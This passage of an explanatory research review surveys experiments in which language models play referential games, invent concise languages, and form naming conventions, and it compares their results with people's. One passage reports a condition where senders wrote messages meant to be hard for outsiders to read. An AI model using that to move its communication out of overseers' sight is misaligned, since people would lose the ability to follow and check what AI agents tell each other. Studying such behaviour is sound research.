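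The finding for Gemma has two weak points. When another wording replaced the true account, the outsider did 18 points better instead, which Denamganaï cannot explain. Part of the 12-point advantage could also come from Gemma's receiver being a better reader in general, since it was better than Qwen's own receiver at telling which conversation one of Qwen's explanations described.

Private conventions can't explain how both systems failed. A language model got 12% of the way to perfect ranking when it read Qwen's explanations and about 25% when it read Gemma's, but 92% to 100% when it read the conversations themselves. The explanations usually identified the right conversation but left out the details that separate a true account from a slightly false one. Denamganaï had predicted this because the game never requires the sender to rule out a similar alternative.

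## Vision-language models asked to invent a concise language

Carmeli and colleagues gave existing vision-language models written instructions for a referential game and asked them to invent a more concise language for it. Like the models in the previous section, these already knew English, but they did not go on to learn from reward.

The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen2-VL, Mistral's Pixtral and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. In each round, the sender and receiver saw the same ten images, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. Each result averages 300 rounds with different images, so its standard error is at most 2.9 percentage points. The images came from three collections: real and made-up flags, photographs of everyday scenes, and CLEVR's computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders.

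In the natural-language condition, the sender described the target in English within a word limit. In the concise condition, a round had three steps:

1. The sender invented a list of new words for the ten images and defined each word in English.
2. The receiver either got this list or made its own from the same images.
3. The sender learned which image was the target and described it within the word limit, and the receiver chose.

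The researchers also tested receivers that did not know about the new language and read the messages as English. In another condition, the researchers asked senders for messages that outsiders would find hard to read. People and models without the sender's word list found the target much less often with these messages than with English descriptions.

### Ten characters for a flag

With messages of about 10 characters, GPT-4o pairs chose the correct flag 89% of the time in the concise language and 79% in English. The difference is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The concise language also did better than English on the photographs at every length limit.

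Receivers unaware of the new language did worse, by 10 to 15 points on average for flags and 30 to 40 points for CLEVR. In one round the target was the Swiss flag. The sender's list defined "Redcross" as a red background with a white cross, and a receiver with the list chose correctly. The unaware receiver looked for a red cross and chose the wrong flag.

When limited to a single word in the English condition, GPT-4o also used new words for 46% of flags, 14% of photographs and 64% of CLEVR scenes. With a limit of two words, the share fell to 1% or less. Pixtral used new words for 75% of flags and Maverick for 22%. Qwen never did, but it tended to ignore the limit, averaging three words per flag in one set of results, which reduced the need for new words.

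Many of these words are English phrases with the spaces removed, such as "redsunbluesky" and "Surfdog". Others, such as "blorple", have no obvious meaning. Carmeli and colleagues describe the new words as spontaneous, but their printed prompt for the English condition ends by asking for a description "using your invented language". If the senders received that wording, the new words were not entirely unprompted. The word limit still mattered, since the new words almost disappeared when the sender could use two words.

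### Where the gain failed to appear

The table gives the results for a one-word limit with the same model in both roles. The figures in brackets are average message lengths in characters.

| Images | Model | English | Concise, receiver's own list | Concise, sender's list shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | GPT-4o | 64% (8.5) | 74% (8.5) | 92% (8.6) |
| Flags | Qwen | 77% (16.7) | 46% (10.5) | 53% (10.7) |
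| Flags | Pixtral | 10% (7.0) | 38% (9.3) | 39% (9.4) |
| Photographs | GPT-4o | 94% (7.6) | 98% (9.2) | 97% (9.2) |
| Photographs | Qwen | 48% (5.9) | 30% (6.9) | 34% (7.0) |
| Photographs | Pixtral | 15% (7.4) | 23% (6.0) | 26% (6.0) |
| CLEVR | GPT-4o | 47% (7.7) | 22% (15.2) | 57% (13.4) |
| CLEVR | Qwen | 54% (15.8) | 18% (32.4) | 21% (33.8) |
| CLEVR | Pixtral | 12% (9.4) | 16% (9.8) | 15% (9.9) |

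Only GPT-4o on flags made a large gain from a sound baseline, and the size of that gain is uncertain because Carmeli and colleagues' main results put its one-word English score at 78% instead of 64%. The higher score would halve the gain. Qwen did worse with an invented language on all three collections. On CLEVR, its invented messages were meant to be concise but were twice as long as its English ones. Pixtral's gains are hard to interpret because its English scores were close to chance, and the researchers suspect a technical fault.

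On the photographs, GPT-4o's invented words were slightly more accurate than its English ones but also longer, so accuracy per character was higher in English.

On CLEVR, GPT-4o gained ten points when it shared its list, but its messages were nearly twice as long. When the receiver made its own list, success fell to less than half the English score. This may be because the definitions often described a single object, such as a metallic cube, while each scene had several objects and many scenes could include a metallic cube.

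In most cases, using a few more English words worked at least as well as inventing a word. With a limit of five words, GPT-4o's English descriptions succeeded for 94% of flags, 92% of photographs and 88% of CLEVR scenes. Invented words are therefore mainly useful when the word limit is extremely low.

### What the word lists contain

The word lists in the concise condition usually had about as many entries as there were images, averaging 10.6 entries for GPT-4o and 8.6 for Maverick. One list for ten made-up flags defined "Rondak" as a red background with a black-outlined circle. A receiver with this list can look up the word and find an English description of the target. Each word can label a whole image, as long as its entry fits only one image.

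The higher accuracy is real, but the length comparison counts only the final message and omits the list of definitions, which is most of what the receiver had to read. The ten definitions in the "Rondak" list total about 110 English words, while the target's definition alone has seven. A shared list would save words only if the two agents used it for a dozen or more messages about the same flags, and in these experiments the sender made a new list every round.

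When GPT-4o described flags with one invented word, GPT-4o receivers without the sender's list succeeded 74% of the time if they made their own list and 71% if they knew nothing of the new language. Making a list thus seems to have added little, and most of the success must have come from words that were understandable without one, such as "tricolor" or "redyelgrnbar".

People could also understand some of the invented words. Fifteen participants saw GPT-4o's messages about made-up flags without the word list. They chose correctly 85% of the time with five-word English descriptions and 43% with a single invented word, compared with 10% for guessing. The drop reflects both the new vocabulary and the shorter message. GPT-4o receivers scored 97% and 71% on the same tests, so their lead over people grew from 12 points to 28. Carmeli and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may be better at the task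 or at decoding messages from a similar model.

The invented languages supplement English more than they replace it. When limited to one word, GPT-4o took it from its own list of invented words 99% of the time for flags, 98% for photographs and 85% for CLEVR. When allowed five words, the share of words from the list fell to 45%, 24% and 11%, and messages such as "Florvase on dining table" became typical.

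The codes are more clearly task-oriented in the broader sense, because the senders chose words to separate the target from the other nine images. GPT-4o's one-word English descriptions of CLEVR scenes succeeded 50% of the time when it could see the other images and 17% when it could not. Maverick's score on flags was 67% with the other images and 21% without them. A sender that sees only the target may write "flag", which is accurate but doesn't distinguish the target from other flags. Qwen, however, did better when it saw only the target.

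### Starting from a made-up language

Carmeli and colleagues let the models build on English. In *Searching for Structure*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024) instead gave two copies of the language model Llama 3 70B a language of random syllables, with names such as "watopo" for 27 objects that differed in shape, colour and number. The game used only text. Each prompt listed the names of 14 other objects, and the model had to name the target or work out which of several objects a name referred to. The two copies switched roles, and whenever one named an object, the new name replaced the old one in its list. The list also recorded whether the last attempt had succeeded.

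The agents succeeded in about 70% of the first round of play and 75% of the last, compared with at most 25% for guessing. Topographic similarity rose significantly, although nobody had asked for structure and no weights changed. In the most structured of the 15 runs, names ended in "su" for one object, "pepi" for two and "pitite" for three, and names for one of the shapes usually began with "ginu". But the agents had largely stopped naming the colour, so "ginupepi" meant two objects of that shape in any of the three colours.

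The names also grew longer as play went on, while in similar experiments with people they usually become shorter. In six chains of eight generations, each new pair learned from its predecessors' names. Later generations reproduced the names more accurately, but the names became even longer and more ambiguous. The share of distinct names fell from 71% to 52%, and success in the game did not improve. Kouwenhoven and colleagues attribute this to the models not needing to memorise the names, because the whole vocabulary fits in the prompt. As with the from-scratch agents that filled every available position in their messages, nothing penalised these models for using long names.

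People may shape such languages to fit their own habits. According to Carmeli and colleagues, Kouwenhoven's team followed this up in 2025 by studying pairs of people, pairs of models and mixed pairs. All three kinds of pair developed a working vocabulary, and the mixed pairs' conventions were closer to those of people.

### Repeated games in English

Several experiments have tested whether models that speak English shorten their descriptions when the same objects keep coming up, as people do. Three of them compared how often pairs succeeded at the beginning and end of the game.

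*Comparing Human & Machine Communication Patterns through a Tangram Game* (2025) reports on a six-round tangram game in which the model pairs got the full conversation history and reports of their accuracy. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) had one partner describe twelve baskets, in order, to another who could reply freely. The 89 pairs each discussed the same baskets four times, producing 356 dialogues. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, used ten tangrams, each described five times. Partners swapped roles every round, and both saw afterwards which image was the target and which the receiver had chosen.

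| Experiment | Models | Two people | Two models | Person and model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 tangram study | Five vision-language models | 78% to 96% | Stayed between 10% and 30% | Not tested |
| Zeng and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 80% to over 90% | 92% to 77% | Fell steeply from 85% if the model described; low and flat if the person did |
| Jones and colleagues | GPT-5 | 81% to 93% | 56% to 99% | 54% to about 70% |

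People improved in all three experiments and used fewer words. In Jones and colleagues' game, their descriptions shrank from 20 words to 6, while the GPT-5 pairs' went from 58 to 56. Comparisons such as "the ice skater" made up 68% of people's descriptions of the shapes but only 5% of the GPT-5 pairs'. The models mainly described geometric parts, often mixed with a comparison.

The falling accuracy of Zeng and colleagues' model pairs is limited evidence about language. In later rounds the model sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, which lowers the score even if every description is clear. The researchers had also turned off GPT-5.2's reasoning to keep its replies fast. In follow-up tests with reasoning, pairs matched between 92% and 100% of baskets in the last round. With at most two runs per setting, these tests are not conclusive, but they suggest that the setup caused some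 of the decline. Longer messages and needless confirmations are better evidence that the models differ from people. The model pairs began with about three times as many words as the human pairs and never used fewer in later rounds.

### Whether models adapt to a particular partner

Two people who repeatedly discuss the same shape settle on a name that another pair might not understand. Models could use stable wording because they would describe the shape the same way to anyone. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, tested this by comparing real pairs with artificial ones. They made each artificial pair by matching a round from one real pair with a round from another real pair that had the same target and came at a similar point in the game. The two halves of an artificial pair had both discussed the shape, but never with each other.

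Among people, the use of shared expressions depended heavily on a shared history. The odds that a turn contained one were nearly seven times as high in real pairs as in artificial ones. For GPT-5, about 98% of turns contained a shared expression in both kinds of pair. The GPT-5 pairs still won 95% of rounds, but they used about 59 words or word pieces per turn, compared with 7 for people. People's descriptions shrank to about 30% of their initial length, while the models' stayed at about 90%.

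The test is less decisive for GPT-5 than for people. Because 98% of its turns already contain a shared expression, a shared history can increase the figure almost no further, and long descriptions of the same shape are bound to overlap. The models also had less practice, because the researchers ended a session if the sender gave away the target's label. Model pairs referred to each shape only 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 for people.

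These results also complicate Jones and colleagues' finding that two copies of GPT-5 form conventions. The copies' low starting score suggests that they did not understand each other's first descriptions, and the later rise suggests that they learned to. But a receiver could reach 99% by remembering which image a nearly identical description had referred to earlier. Without a control like Wang and colleagues', it is unclear how much of the wording the pair worked out together.

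### What prompting leaves untested

Carmeli and colleagues' four models date from 2024 and 2025, and results like these become outdated quickly. The five models in the 2025 tangram study rarely picked the right shape, but GPT-5 pairs almost always did a few months later. Newer models may well invent better words for CLEVR, but they would still start from English, so their languages would not show what agents develop without a prior language.

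The prompt also determines part of the result. Carmeli and colleagues asked GPT-4o to invent words and use as few as possible, and it did both. Similarly, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to adopt human-like habits: using comparisons, being brief and shortening its descriptions as the game went on. Two copies then reached high accuracy with messages about as short as people's. When GPT-5 played with a person, the messages also became as short as those between people, but accuracy and word overlap stayed lower. By contrast, a model trained on success and brevity learned to shorten its messages for human listeners.

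Carmeli and colleagues also tried to get a language to improve over several rounds without training. In one test, the sender merged its old word list with a new one. In another, the ten images stayed the same, and the sender revised its word list before each description. Neither change raised accuracy. The only new information in each round was whether the last guess had been right. The researchers conclude that a language probably needs training to improve with use.
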